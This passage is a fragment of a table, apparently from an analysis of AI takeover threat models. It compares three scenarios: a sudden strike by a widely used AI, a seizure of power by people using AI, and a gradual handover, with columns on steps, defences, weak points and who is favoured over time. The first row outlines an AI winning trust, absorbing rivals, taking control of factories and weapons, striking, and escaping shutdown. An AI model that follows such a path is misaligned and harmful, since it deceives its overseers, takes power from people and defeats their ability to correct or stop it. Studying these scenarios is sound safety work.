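| Sudden strike by widely used AI | Win trust; absorb or join rivals; control factories and weapons; strike | Independent defences and trustworthy rival AI | Mergers; faults that all the models share; defences that the attacker built | Defenders, if enough of them survive; the attacker only if people can't shut it down | Defenders while they are independent; the attacker afterwards |
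| Seizure of power by people using AI | Gain sole command of strong AI; replace people who could refuse; seize office; enforce with machines | Refusal to obey; divided command | Automated forces; hidden loyalties | New plotters after a failure; defenders while rulers still need people | Defenders now; plotters as automation spreads |
| Gradual handover | AI takes over the work; institutions stop needing people; reversal becomes unaffordable | Laws and skills that people secure while they still have influence | Competition; dependence | People, at a higher cost each year | Nobody is attacking, but delay favours the handover |
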